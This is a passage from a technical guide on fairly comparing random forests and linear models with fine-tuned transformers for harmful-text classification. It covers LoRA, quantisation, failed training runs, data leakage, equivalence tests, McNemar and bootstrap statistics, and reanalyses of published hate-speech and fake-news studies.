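Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes how the training works and leaves the pretrained weights as they are. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, it trains two thin matrices, $B$ ($d \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times d$), and uses

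$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

With $d$ = 768 and $r$ = 8, $W$ has 589,824 entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have 12,288, or 2% as many. In *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, Bui and Wang (2026) count about 787,500 trainable parameters for RoBERTa-large with LoRA and 350 million without it. LoRA saves memory during training, but each new text still has to go through the full network. Girón and colleagues used LoRA, with $r$ = 8 and $\alpha$ = 32, for large language models but fine-tuned RoBERTa in full, a sensible default for a network that small.

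Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts their size to about a quarter. Each weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127, multiplied by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.004, a weight of 0.1234 is stored as 31, which gives 31 × 0.004 = 0.124. Rounding errors this small often do no harm, but not always, especially with fewer bits. When Girón and colleagues had language models answer their checklist, a 4-bit Llama model with 8 billion parameters did worse on all five datasets than an uncompressed one with 3 billion, and they suspected that compression was the cause. Other 4-bit models did well. Anyone who plans to deploy a compressed classifier should test the compressed version.

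### Six legal datasets in 2023

*Linear Classifier* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much damage one overlooked setting can do. It uses six datasets from LexGLUE, a benchmark of legal texts. In the two ECtHR datasets, the classifier is given the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights and predicts which articles of the Convention the court found violated (ECtHR A) or the applicant said were violated (ECtHR B). In SCOTUS, it predicts the subject of US Supreme Court opinions. The other three datasets contain European Union laws, contract clauses and sentences from terms of service.

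Their simple models were linear support vector machines on the TF-IDF values of single words, one for each label. An improved version also tuned a threshold for each label by cross-validation. Against these they ran BERT on the first 512 tokens of each text, after a search over two maximum lengths, three learning rates and two rates of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Then they ran BERT again with the settings that LexGLUE's creators had used. The scores are micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all labels before calculating precision and recall:

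| Dataset | Average words | Linear, plain | Linear, tuned thresholds | BERT, first 512 tokens | BERT, LexGLUE settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | 1,662 | 0.640 | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.702 |
| ECtHR B | 1,662 | 0.728 | 0.761 | 0.698 | 0.788 |
| SCOTUS | 6,860 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.671 | 0.708 |
| EUR-LEX | 1,204 | 0.720 | 0.747 | 0.708 | 0.716 |
| LEDGAR | 113 | 0.864 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.881 |
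| UNFAIR-ToS | 33 | 0.949 | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.953 |

On the four datasets with long documents, the direct run of BERT lost to even the plain linear model. It was also far slower and larger:

| Dataset | Linear, plain | Linear, tuned thresholds | BERT, one run | BERT with search | Weights in linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | 28 s | 59 s | 59 min 48 s | 5 h 8 min | 0.9 million |
| ECtHR B | 29 s | 1 min | 1 h 2 min | 5 h 51 min | 0.9 million |
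| SCOTUS | 1 min 11 s | 2 min 11 s | 39 min 49 s | 3 h 21 min | 1.6 million |
| EUR-LEX | 4 min 2 s | 28 min 8 s | 6 h 38 min | 38 h 14 min | 14.7 million |
| LEDGAR | 28 s | 3 min 26 s | 8 h 44 min | 43 h 48 min | 2.0 million |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 2 s | 3 s | 47 min 48 s | 4 h 5 min | 0.05 million |

BERT has 110 million parameters whatever the dataset. The linear model has one weight for each pair of word and label, so on ECtHR A, with 92,402 words and 10 labels, it has about 924,000.

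The times of 28 seconds and 5 hours 8 minutes differ by a factor of 660, but they aren't directly comparable because the longer one covers the whole search, on four graphics cards, and a final training run. One run of BERT with default settings took 128 times as long as the plain linear model, which is still a large difference, particularly as the linear model ran on an ordinary processor. The model that scored 0.686 took 59 seconds, not 28.

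BERT did badly on ECtHR because its 512-token limit cut off most of the text. The average case has 1,662 words, so 512 tokens cover at most 31% of it, and less in practice because BERT splits rare words into pieces. TF-IDF, by contrast, counts the words of the whole document. LexGLUE deals with this by splitting each document into up to 64 segments of up to 128 tokens, or up to 8,192 tokens in all. BERT processes each segment separately, and a second, smaller transformer combines the results. This change raised BERT's score on ECtHR A from 0.619 to 0.702, which beats the best linear model. A run took 10 hours 27 minutes.

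Even with splitting, BERT still trailed by eight points on SCOTUS. Perhaps the subject of an opinion is easy to tell from its vocabulary, which would suit a method that counts words.

The comparison was also uneven because Lin and colleagues trained the linear models on the training and validation data together, but BERT on the training data alone. When they retrained BERT on both, its score on EUR-LEX rose from 0.708 to 0.756, ahead of the linear model's 0.747. So on that dataset the linear model seems to have won only because it had more data. On ECtHR A, retraining hardly improved BERT's score (0.624), as one would expect if the missing text was the problem.

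None of these datasets is about harmful text, and the simple models don't include a random forest. A 33-word post fits easily into 512 tokens, but truncation could cut off the evidence in forum threads, long chatbot conversations and prompts with whole documents pasted in.

### Longer inputs since then

ModernBERT takes 8,192 tokens at once, so documents of this length no longer need to be split. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) fine-tuned it on SCOTUS with limits of 512 and 8,192 tokens. The longer limit raised the base model's micro-F1 from 0.703 to 0.757 and the large model's from 0.727 to 0.779. (The paper's headings for micro- and macro-F1 appear to be swapped, judging by a score it copies from LexGLUE, so its scores are reported here with the headings reversed.) Further pretraining on US court opinions brought the large model to 0.785.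 The linear model from 2023, which was also trained on the validation data, scored 0.789.

*Polish ModernBERT* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas et al., 2026) compares matched Polish models trained with the two length limits, with scores averaged over five seeds. On ECtHR cases translated into Polish, the base model's score was 59.3 with the shorter limit and 65.3 with the longer one for violated articles, and 61.4 and 68.0 for alleged ones. The long version also had some extra pretraining, so length may not explain the whole gain. On BAN-PL, a harmful-content dataset, both versions scored 93.1. On CBD, another harmful-content dataset, the base model scored 2.8 points higher with the longer limit and the large model 1.1 points lower, which looks like noise.

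### Signs of a failed run

The easiest check is to count how many texts the model gives each label. Bui and Wang say a model is in a "collapsed state" when it gives every text the same label, and they attribute this to gradients that cancel out. For example, if a batch has nine harmless texts and one harmful one, and the network scores all ten at 0.1, the slopes $p_i - y_i$ are 0.1 for each harmless text and −0.9 for the harmful one, so they add up to zero. If the network's internal representations of the ten texts are also nearly identical, as Bui and Wang found in a collapsed run, the weights barely change and the model keeps labelling everything harmless.

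Mosbach and colleagues count a run as failed if its accuracy is no better than always guessing the most common label. In their failed runs on a roughly balanced dataset, the training loss stayed near ln 2, or 0.693, which is the loss from giving every text a probability of 0.5. A failed run can have a lower loss when harmful texts are rare. With 7.9% toxic comments, as in Dhara and Sheth's test data, a model that had learned only that percentage would have a loss of 0.28, which could be mistaken for a sign that training was working.

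Published comparisons can include failed fine-tuning runs. In the MetaHate study, GPT-2 had an accuracy of 0.615, although labelling every comment harmless would have scored about 0.79. The other nine transformers all reached at least 0.86 with the same settings, so GPT-2's score more likely reflects a failed run than the model's ability.

An AUC below 0.5 means harmless texts tend to score higher than harmful ones. Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, report an AUC of 0.400 for DistilBERT on a set of tweets with much implicit hate. RoBERTa's AUC on the same tweets fell from 0.561 to 0.401 after they added synthetic examples and class weights. Their TF-IDF model scored 0.312. When such different models all score below chance, the labels or the scoring code may well be wrong. Girón and colleagues report an even lower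 AUC of 0.149 for a DeBERTa run. Reversed labels are the first thing to check in such cases.

Some errors inflate the simple model's own score. After Nge and colleagues added reworded copies of the training sentences, their TF-IDF model scored 0.982 on Stormfront in both accuracy and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for each class). But only 11% of the original sentences are hateful, and with that balance a model with an accuracy of 0.982 can have a macro-F1 of at most about 0.96, so the test data must have had a different balance. They describe cross-validating this model within the training portion, so reworded copies of the same sentence probably ended up on both sides of the split. The transformers' scores don't show this pattern, and none had an accuracy above 0.93 with the same augmentation.

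The last sign is a wide spread in accuracy across random seeds. Bui and Wang fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with ten seeds on each of six language tasks, and the standard deviation of its accuracy ranged from 5 to 16 points. With a spread that wide, chance could decide whether a single run beats a random forest. Zero spread is also suspicious. One method they tested scored exactly 55% with all ten seeds because every run had collapsed. Smaller models seem more stable, as Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability in BERT-base. For larger models, they recommend a warm-up, a lower learning rate with more epochs, and the Adam optimiser's bias correction, which the original BERT recipe left out.

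Runs with similar scores can still classify individual texts differently. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) points out that this can happen even when their accuracy is identical, so whether the software removes a particular post may depend on the seed.

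## Setting up a fair test of accuracy

A test can be unfair even if the forest is well built and the transformer is well tuned. Most of the precautions work only if the tester takes them before seeing any results, so they appear below in the order to take them.

### The equivalence margin

The equivalence margin is the largest accuracy loss at which two classifiers still count as matched, and it should depend on the loss's practical consequences. On a platform with a million posts a day, 1% of them harmful, a forest with recall 2 percentage points lower than a transformer's misses 200 more harmful posts every day. The platform's operator has to decide whether the forest's savings justify that loss. The operator should decide before the test, because it is hard to judge honestly after seeing that the gap is, say, 2.3 points.

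Published margins vary a lot. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), which compares interpretable models with large pretrained ones, uses 0.005 AUC, partly because changing the random seed alone causes differences of about that size. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points of accuracy because its paired comparisons couldn't detect a smaller difference, and recommends a smaller margin where wrong actions have serious consequences. A margin based on the size of the test set has little to do with how much loss is acceptable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests tying the margin to something concrete, such as a service agreement.

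The tester then compares the margin with a confidence interval for the difference between the models. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, use two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the first method is worse by the margin or more, and one against the possibility that it is better by that much. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having the whole 90% interval inside the margin. Someone who only wants to know whether the cheaper forest is good enough can use a non-inferiority test, which ignores the upper end of the interval. With a margin of 2 points, the results could look like this:

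| 90% interval, forest minus transformer | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.5 to +0.9 | equivalent |
| −1.0 to +3.0 | non-inferior, and the forest may be better |
| −3.1 to +0.5 | undecided |
| −1.8 to −0.4 | equivalent, although the forest is significantly worse |

In the third case, researchers often report a non-significant difference as equal performance, even though the forest could be 3 points worse.

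Knopov and Shvai give an example from an earlier study that compared two training methods with two runs each. The average AUCs differed by only 0.0056, but the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, well beyond the equivalence margin of 0.01. They estimate that two runs per method had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and that raising the chance to 80% would take about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

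The number of runs needed depends on how much the score varies between them. Across 25 BERT models, Knopov and Shvai found a standard deviation of 0.5 accuracy points on a sentiment task, so a margin of 1 point requires about five runs per method. On a small task about whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation was 6.1 points, and the same margin would require 636 runs. These models also differed in their pretraining, so repeatedly fine-tuning the same RoBERTa may give a smaller spread. A larger test set doesn't reduce this variation, because it comes from training.

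### Duplicates, authors and dates

Reposts and copied spam put nearly the same text into a dataset many times. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, a model can classify the second correctly by memorising the first.

A common check splits each text into overlapping sequences of five words or characters, then divides the number of sequences that two texts share by the number that occur in either. For example, "Norlanders are rats and someone should run them out of town" and a copy with "must" in place of "should" each have seven five-word sequences but share only two, so their overlap is 2/12, or 0.17. With five-character sequences, it is 45/63, or 0.71. Character sequences are therefore safer for short posts.

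Neither kind of check catches a thorough paraphrase. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) used one on a dataset with many reworded copies of posts. The check flagged 29% of the 26,228 test records in a random split but missed copies whose wording had changed more. The paper solved this by tracing each copy to its original and using only original posts for validation and testing.

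Copies can also come from the builder's own code. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-examined a system whose developers had included every hateful tweet three times, to balance the classes, and only then split the data. With 15% of the data in the test set, the chance that copies of a given tweet end up on both sides is

$$1 - 0.85^3 - 0.15^3 = 0.38$$

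When Arango and colleagues split the data before copying examples, the macro-F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.796. Another system had learned its word embeddings from all the labelled tweets, including the test tweets. Learning them from the training tweets alone reduced its macro-F1 from 0.931 to 0.731. The TF-IDF vocabulary, feature selection and anything else that the software learns from data should also be based only on the training set.

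Even if every text is distinct, a test can overstate accuracy when the same author's texts appear in both the training and test sets. In the dataset used for both systems, two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that could only recognise those two users would have an F1 of 0.87. When they put all of each author's tweets in either the training set or the test set, the macro-F1 of the two systems fell to 0.439 and 0.349. Some of that drop may be due to how little hateful text was left from other authors, but the original scores were clearly unreliable.

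All of an author's posts should go on the same side of the split between training and test data, and so should all the messages in a thread. This requires author identifiers, which dataset publishers often leave out for privacy reasons. Splitting by date, with the newest texts as the test set, comes closer to how a platform would use the classifier. The split by author is still needed, because prolific authors post both before and after the cutoff date.

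### Inputs and tuning budgets

Both models should get the same texts, and any cleaning should be done only when preparing the forest's features. The transformer's length limit shouldn't cut off the evidence, as it did for BERT on the long legal documents.

The amount of tuning can change which model is more accurate. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (*Show Your Work*, 2019) ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network, a type of network older than the transformer, on a sentiment dataset, with randomly chosen settings for each trial. Logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy when tuning was limited to fewer than 10 trials, and the network did when more trials were allowed.

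Dodge and colleagues calculate these expectations from trials that the researcher has already run. If $F(v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or less, and $F(v^-)$ the share that scored less than $v$, the expected best score from $n$ trials is

$$\sum_v v\left[F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\right]$$

Suppose five trials scored 0.80, 0.82, 0.83, 0.85 and 0.88. The expected best score is then 0.836 with one trial, 0.851 with two and 0.869 with five. It stays below 0.88 because the formula samples with replacement, so the same trial can come up more than once. Readers can use a graph of the expected best score against the number of trials to see which model is ahead for the number of trials they can run.

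Transformers can be just as sensitive to their settings. *Clash of the models* (2026) compared BERT and related models on classifying news articles. Changing the settings moved BERT's score by 0.11, while the best and worst models differed by 0.15.

The tester can set a tuning budget in trials or in hours, and the two can lead to very different searches. In the fake-news audit described below, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026), computing TF-IDF features and training logistic regression took about 13 seconds on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning DistilBERT took about six minutes on a laptop's graphics card. An hour therefore allows about 285 trials of the linear model but only nine or ten of DistilBERT. *TabBioMed* (2026) notes that time limits are "not equally exhaustive searches".

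Comparing the models after an equal number of tuning trials suits someone who wants to know how good each can get, while comparing them after equal hours of tuning suits someone with one machine and a deadline. Reporting both results, along with the hardware, is best. If a forest matches RoBERTa with equal hours but loses with equal trials, RoBERTa probably needed more tuning than the hours allowed.

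The time limit also has to be enforced. *Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) re-examines a result from the authors' own software, Orcetra, which searches automatically for a good model. Orcetra had beaten two established rivals on 57% of 513 datasets, with a limit of 60 seconds per dataset. But it checked the time limit only before starting a new candidate model, and took a median of 120 seconds. It also chose its final model by score on the test data, while its rivals used only training data. When Zhang and Zhao fixed both problems and reran the comparison on some of the datasets, Orcetra's win rate there fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Choosing on the test data accounted for 4.8 points of the drop, and unequal amounts of computing for most of the rest.

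### Thresholds and rare harms

The thresholds should come from validation data, preferably the same data for both models. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, compares a transformer with TF-IDF models using thresholds chosen on validation data, but the transformer's thresholds come from a different validation set. This makes small differences in the models' scores harder to interpret.

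The threshold matters so much because harmful texts are usually rare. If a share $\pi$ of texts is harmful, and the classifier has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, of which 1% are harmful, and two classifiers both have 90% recall:

| | 5% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
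| Harmful posts flagged, of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless posts flagged, of 99,000 | 4,950 | 990 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 47.6% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 92.5% | 94.5% |

The two classifiers differ in accuracy by only 2 points on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, but on the platform one wrongly flags five times as many posts as the other.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is more useful to a builder than accuracy on a balanced set. The tester sets each model's threshold so that the model flags, say, 1% of the harmless validation texts, then compares the models' recall on the test set. A builder who knows what share of texts on their platform is harmful can work out precision from the recall and the false-positive rate.

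The false-positive rate on the test data will differ somewhat from 1%, so the tester should report it too. Measuring it precisely takes a lot of harmless texts. With 1,000 texts, a true rate of 1% produces about 10 false alarms, and chance could easily put the measured rate anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000, that range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%.

### Testing once, on enough texts

The tester should run each finished model on the test set only once. If the tester tries many versions and reports the best, part of the winning score is luck. Zhang and Zhao found that this added at most 0.27 accuracy points to their scores, less than they expected, because luck in a shared test set largely raises or lowers all the candidates' scores together. But a forest trains so quickly that it may get many more tries than the transformer, which could inflate its score more.

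When both models score the same texts, only the texts that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for this situation, uses only those. Suppose the models disagree in correctness on 10% of 1,000 texts:

| | Forest right | Forest wrong |
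|---|---|---|
| Transformer right | 850 | 60 |
| Transformer wrong | 40 | 50 |

The transformer's accuracy is 91% and the forest's is 89%. If the models were equally good, the 100 disputed texts would split like 100 coin tosses. The standard error of the gap is about $\sqrt{60+40}/1{,}000$, or 1 point, so the 2-point gap is two standard errors. McNemar's statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4$$

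which gives a p-value of 0.046. The exact version of the test, which counts coin tosses directly, gives 0.057. A 2-point gap on 1,000 texts is therefore borderline evidence that the transformer is better. It certainly doesn't show that the forest is within 2 points, because the 90% interval runs from −3.6 to −0.4.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% level. With $n$ texts and a share $d$ on which the models disagree in correctness, it is

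$$2.80\sqrt{d/n}$$

In the example above, this is 2.8 points. Detecting a 2-point gap would take about 1,960 texts. If the models' true accuracy were equal, about 2,140 texts would give an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other. If the models disagreed half as often, each test would need half as many texts.

Many published test sets have been too small to support the claims researchers based on them. Card and colleagues estimated in 2020 that on SST-2, a sentiment benchmark with 1,821 test sentences, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.0 point for the improvement to be reliably detectable. Papers reported an average improvement of 0.57 points.

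If the margin is for recall, these sample sizes apply only to the harmful texts. If 1% of texts are harmful, a random sample would need about 200,000 texts to include 2,000 harmful ones. Testers therefore usually have to add harmful texts to the sample, which is fine as long as they calculate recall and the false-positive rate separately.

McNemar's test covers accuracy but can't handle F1, AUC or recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The paired bootstrap can:

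1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the test set, the same way that a forest draws one for each tree.
2. Calculate the measure for both models on this same sample, and take the difference.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest and highest 5%. The rest form a 90% interval, which the tester can compare with the margin.

Drawing the same texts for both models keeps the comparison paired, so an unusually hard sample affects both. If the test set contains several posts per author, the tester should draw authors and include all of their posts, because posts by the same author aren't independent. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) offers a formula-based non-inferiority test for such grouped data, intended for cases where the candidate model is simpler or cheaper than the reference model.

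Both methods treat the trained models as fixed, so the tester still has to repeat the comparison with several seeds.

### A fake-news corpus with shortcuts

Verma's September 2026 audit shows how a random split can favor the wrong model. The corpus has 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it.

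Verma trained a classifier on the subject field alone and got an F1 of 1.000, because genuine and fake articles never had the same subject label. The name Reuters appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and in almost none of the fake ones. In a random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data.

Logistic regression on TF-IDF features had an F1 of 0.994 on the uncleaned text and 0.981 after Verma removed the agency's name and the duplicates, a surprisingly small drop. Training on 543 articles still gave 0.933, and deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights left 0.926. Those words included "said", "video" and the names of weekdays, so the model was mostly recognising a news agency's house style.

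Verma then compared the best of four linear models with DistilBERT on the cleaned corpus, using three different splits. The table gives F1 and average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall and needs no threshold:

| Split | F1, linear | F1, DistilBERT | Average precision, linear | Average precision, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 1.000 |
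| By date | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| By subject | 0.807 | 0.259 | 0.948 | 0.871 |

DistilBERT did better than the linear model on the random split but much worse on new subjects, where it labelled nearly everything fake. Some of the drop in F1 comes from the class balance, since 46% of the articles were fake in the random test set and only 12% in the subject test set. With the balance adjusted to match, the F1 on new subjects was 0.943 for the linear model and 0.689 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT had lower average precision than the linear model with all five seeds that Verma tried.

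DistilBERT's validation F1 was 0.9995 before the test on new subjects. The validation articles covered the same subjects as the training articles, so this score did not show that the model would do worse on new ones. Splitting the articles by date did not show it either, presumably because the outlets kept their style over the period.

Finally, Verma tested the models on LIAR, a collection of politicians' short statements that fact-checkers had rated. The AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and every model was less accurate than a classifier that always answers "real".

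This is too little evidence to conclude that transformers generalise worse than simple models. Verma fine-tuned one small transformer for two epochs without tuning any settings, didn't include a random forest, and used a corpus with unusually strong shortcuts. The audit is stronger evidence that its quick checks are useful. Before comparing a random forest with a transformer, a builder can train a model on the metadata alone, train a linear model on 2% of the texts, and read the words with the largest weights. If any of these checks suggests a shortcut, a high score for the random forest or the transformer is weak evidence that it can detect harmful text.

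### When annotators disagree

Wrong or disputed labels limit how well any classifier can appear to do. Suppose a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong, at random, in a two-way classification. A model with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model would score 90%, a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would score 82%. The cap is the same for a forest and a transformer, and the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the share of wrong labels. With 20% wrong labels, a true gap of 3 points would look like 1.8 points, and a careless tester could declare the models equivalent to within 2 points.

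Majority votes reduce labelling errors, but with only three annotators many remain. If each annotator independently gives the right label 80% of the time, the majority label is right 89.6% of the time with three annotators and 94.2% with five.

*TamilEOT* (2026) estimates the ceiling for a real speech dataset for detecting when a caller has finished talking. A check of 197 clips suggested that the labels were 97.1% accurate overall, with 99.3% accuracy where two labelling sources agreed and 93.5% where they didn't. The best model scored 86.1%, so the labels weren't limiting its score. Ceilings based on annotator disagreement are less certain. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) found that they change substantially with the choice of estimator.

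Much of annotators' disagreement about harmful text isn't due to carelessness. *Jury Learning* (2022) cites a toxicity task in which, even allowing for labelling errors, more than a third of annotators on average disagreed with any verdict of "toxic". In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues point out that classifiers for such tasks often have high AUCs but still get a poor reception from users.

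In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. When they were split between "hateful" and "offensive", they had often highlighted much the same words as their reasons, which suggests they read the post in the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful.

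Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT in three ways: on the majority labels, on the proportions of votes, and with a separate output for each annotator. The accuracies show how disputed posts can make different models look equal:

| Training | All test posts | Annotators agreed | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.691 | 0.801 | 0.579 |
| Proportions of votes | 0.691 | 0.802 | 0.577 |
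| One output per annotator | 0.688 | 0.826 | 0.545 |

Overall, the third model is within 0.3 points of the others. It is about 2.5 points better than the first on posts where the annotators agreed and 3.4 points worse on the rest, and the two differences nearly cancel out. A forest and a transformer could tie in the same way, so the tester should report results for agreed and disputed posts separately.

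If the labels are merely careless, the tester can correct the comparison by relabeling only the texts on which the models disagree. With two classes, models that give a text the same label are either both right or both wrong, so that text doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the McNemar example, the tester could have several annotators relabel the 100 disputed texts, without telling them which model gave which label. Errors in the other 900 labels would still affect each model's own measured accuracy.

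## How close the two come on data like their training data

In most published comparisons on harmful text, a fine-tuned transformer beats a random forest when the training and test data come from the same source, usually by one to seven points of accuracy. The main exception is jailbreak prompts, on which the two nearly tied in one large test. Some studies report F1 in a form that makes the gap look much smaller than it is on the harmful texts.

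### Seven hate-speech datasets

Abusaqer and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 38 model configurations, seven datasets and five-fold cross-validation. Their fourth dataset combines the first three, and the last three come from a larger collection that other researchers assembled from 18 sources. The random forest used TF-IDF features throughout.

| Dataset | Texts | Hateful | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, RoBERTa | F1 on hateful texts, forest | F1 on hateful texts, RoBERTa |
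|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impermium (comments) | 6,594 | 26% | 82.7% | 89.3% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Waseem and Hovy (tweets) | 16,672 | 32% | 83.8% | 85.9% | 0.71* | 0.78* |
| Davidson (tweets) | 24,783 | 83% | 95.0% | 96.5% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The three combined | 48,049 | 58% | 86.9% | 91.5% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Balanced, cleaned | 160,500 | 50% | 81.4% | 86.5% | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Balanced, raw | 267,388 | 50% | 88.5% | 91.9% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
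| Unbalanced, cleaned | 451,709 | 18% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 0.60* | 0.73* |

RoBERTa is more accurate than the random forest on all seven datasets. The Davidson tweets are the only dataset where the forest might pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 percentage points, though it narrowly misses on Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

The asterisks mark recalculated scores. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the published F1s are 0.887 and 0.897, which looks like a near tie. But those numbers fit the published accuracies only if "not hateful" is the class they describe. For a class with F1 of $F$ and an overall error rate of $e$, the share of all texts that the model correctly puts in that class is

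$$t = \frac{F e}{2(1-F)}$$

For the forest, this gives 0.887 × 0.162/(2 × 0.113) = 0.635, the share of all tweets that were harmless and correctly labelled. Harmless tweets make up 67.6% of the dataset, so the forest wrongly flagged 4.1% of all tweets. The rest of its errors, 12.1% of all tweets, must be hateful tweets that it missed. Hateful tweets make up 32.4% of the dataset, so those it caught make up 20.3%, which gives an F1 of 0.71 on the hateful tweets. The same calculation gives RoBERTa 0.78, so the gap between the two models grows from one point to six.

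The published F1s for the largest dataset, 0.871 and 0.905, average over both classes, weighted by class size. If $h$ is the share of hateful texts, $m$ the share of all texts that are hateful and missed, and $f = e - m$ the share wrongly flagged, then

$$F_w = h\,\frac{2(h-m)}{2(h-m)+e} + (1-h)\,\frac{2(1-h-f)}{2(1-h-f)+e}$$

Solving for $m$, the only unknown, gives an F1 on hateful texts of about 0.60 for the forest and 0.73 for RoBERTa. Most of this difference was not visible in the overall scores because most of the texts were harmless.

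By contrast, 83% of the Davidson tweets count as hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.91. The two models differ more on the harmless tweets, of which the forest wrongly flags about 14% and RoBERTa about 8%.

### Errors per 100,000 posts

On the combined dataset, the forest is 86.9% accurate and RoBERTa 91.5%, which works out to 13,100 and 8,520 errors per 100,000 posts. Most of the difference is in missed hateful posts, about 8,200 for the forest and 4,300 for RoBERTa. The forest also wrongly flags about 5,000 harmless posts, compared with 4,200 for RoBERTa.

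Few platforms have 58% hateful posts. If only 1% of 100,000 posts were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, the forest would miss 142 of the 1,000 hateful posts and wrongly flag about 11,600 harmless ones. RoBERTa would miss 75 and wrongly flag about 9,800. Both models would need a much higher threshold for flagging posts, and these results don't show which would lose more recall.

Abusaqer and colleagues also ran the models on cleaned text, without links, usernames, capitals and common words. The cleaning helped the forest and hurt RoBERTa:

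| Errors per 100,000 posts | Random forest | CatBoost (boosted trees) | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 13,100 | 11,400 | 8,520 |
| Cleaned text | 12,210 | 11,580 | 10,600 |

Cleaning the text raised the forest's F1 from 88.3 to 89.1 and lowered RoBERTa's from 92.6 to 90.8, so the gap shrank from 4.3 points to 1.7. More than half of the narrowing comes from RoBERTa getting worse, so testing both models on cleaned text may seem fair but could wrongly suggest that they are nearly equal. When each model gets the text that suits it, the forest makes 3,690 more errors per 100,000 posts than RoBERTa. CatBoost narrows the gap somewhat, with an F1 of 89.6 on raw text.

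The forest's good result on the 267,388 raw texts may be partly due to duplicates. Abusaqer and colleagues removed duplicates from the cleaned collection but don't mention doing so for the raw one. The forest's F1 is 7.1 points higher on the balanced raw dataset than on the balanced cleaned one, and a single decision tree's is 7.6 points higher, while logistic regression and CatBoost gain only about 2. Duplicates would produce this pattern, because deep trees are good at memorising texts that they will see again. The raw text itself is a less likely explanation, because the forest did slightly worse with raw text than with cleaned text on the combined dataset. RoBERTa gained 5.4 points and may also have benefited from duplicates.

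Abusaqer and colleagues also say the traditional models need much less computing power to run. That is very plausible, but they report no training times, model sizes or prediction speeds, so their study supports only their claims about accuracy.

### A million comments from 36 datasets

The MetaHate study by Chapagain and colleagues tested a linear SVM on TF-IDF features rather than a random forest, but it still shows how well a model that needs little compute does with a lot of data. The SVM had an accuracy of 84.7% and an F1 of 0.838, compared with 88.6% and 0.891 for RoBERTa. The best transformer, ELECTRA, had an F1 of 0.898.

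These F1s, too, are weighted averages over both classes, as ELECTRA's error counts confirm. If 21% of the comments are hateful, as in ELECTRA's test data, the formula above gives an F1 on hate of about 0.58 for the SVM and 0.76 for RoBERTa. Both have a precision of about 0.68, but the SVM catches roughly half of the hateful comments and RoBERTa nearly nine in ten.

This difference is much larger than the published five points, and the choice of RoBERTa's threshold doesn't explain it, because RoBERTa has far higher recall than the SVM at equal precision. The SVM may still have been a weak baseline, since Chapagain and colleagues removed common words from its input and don't describe any tuning.

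### What the choice of measure hides

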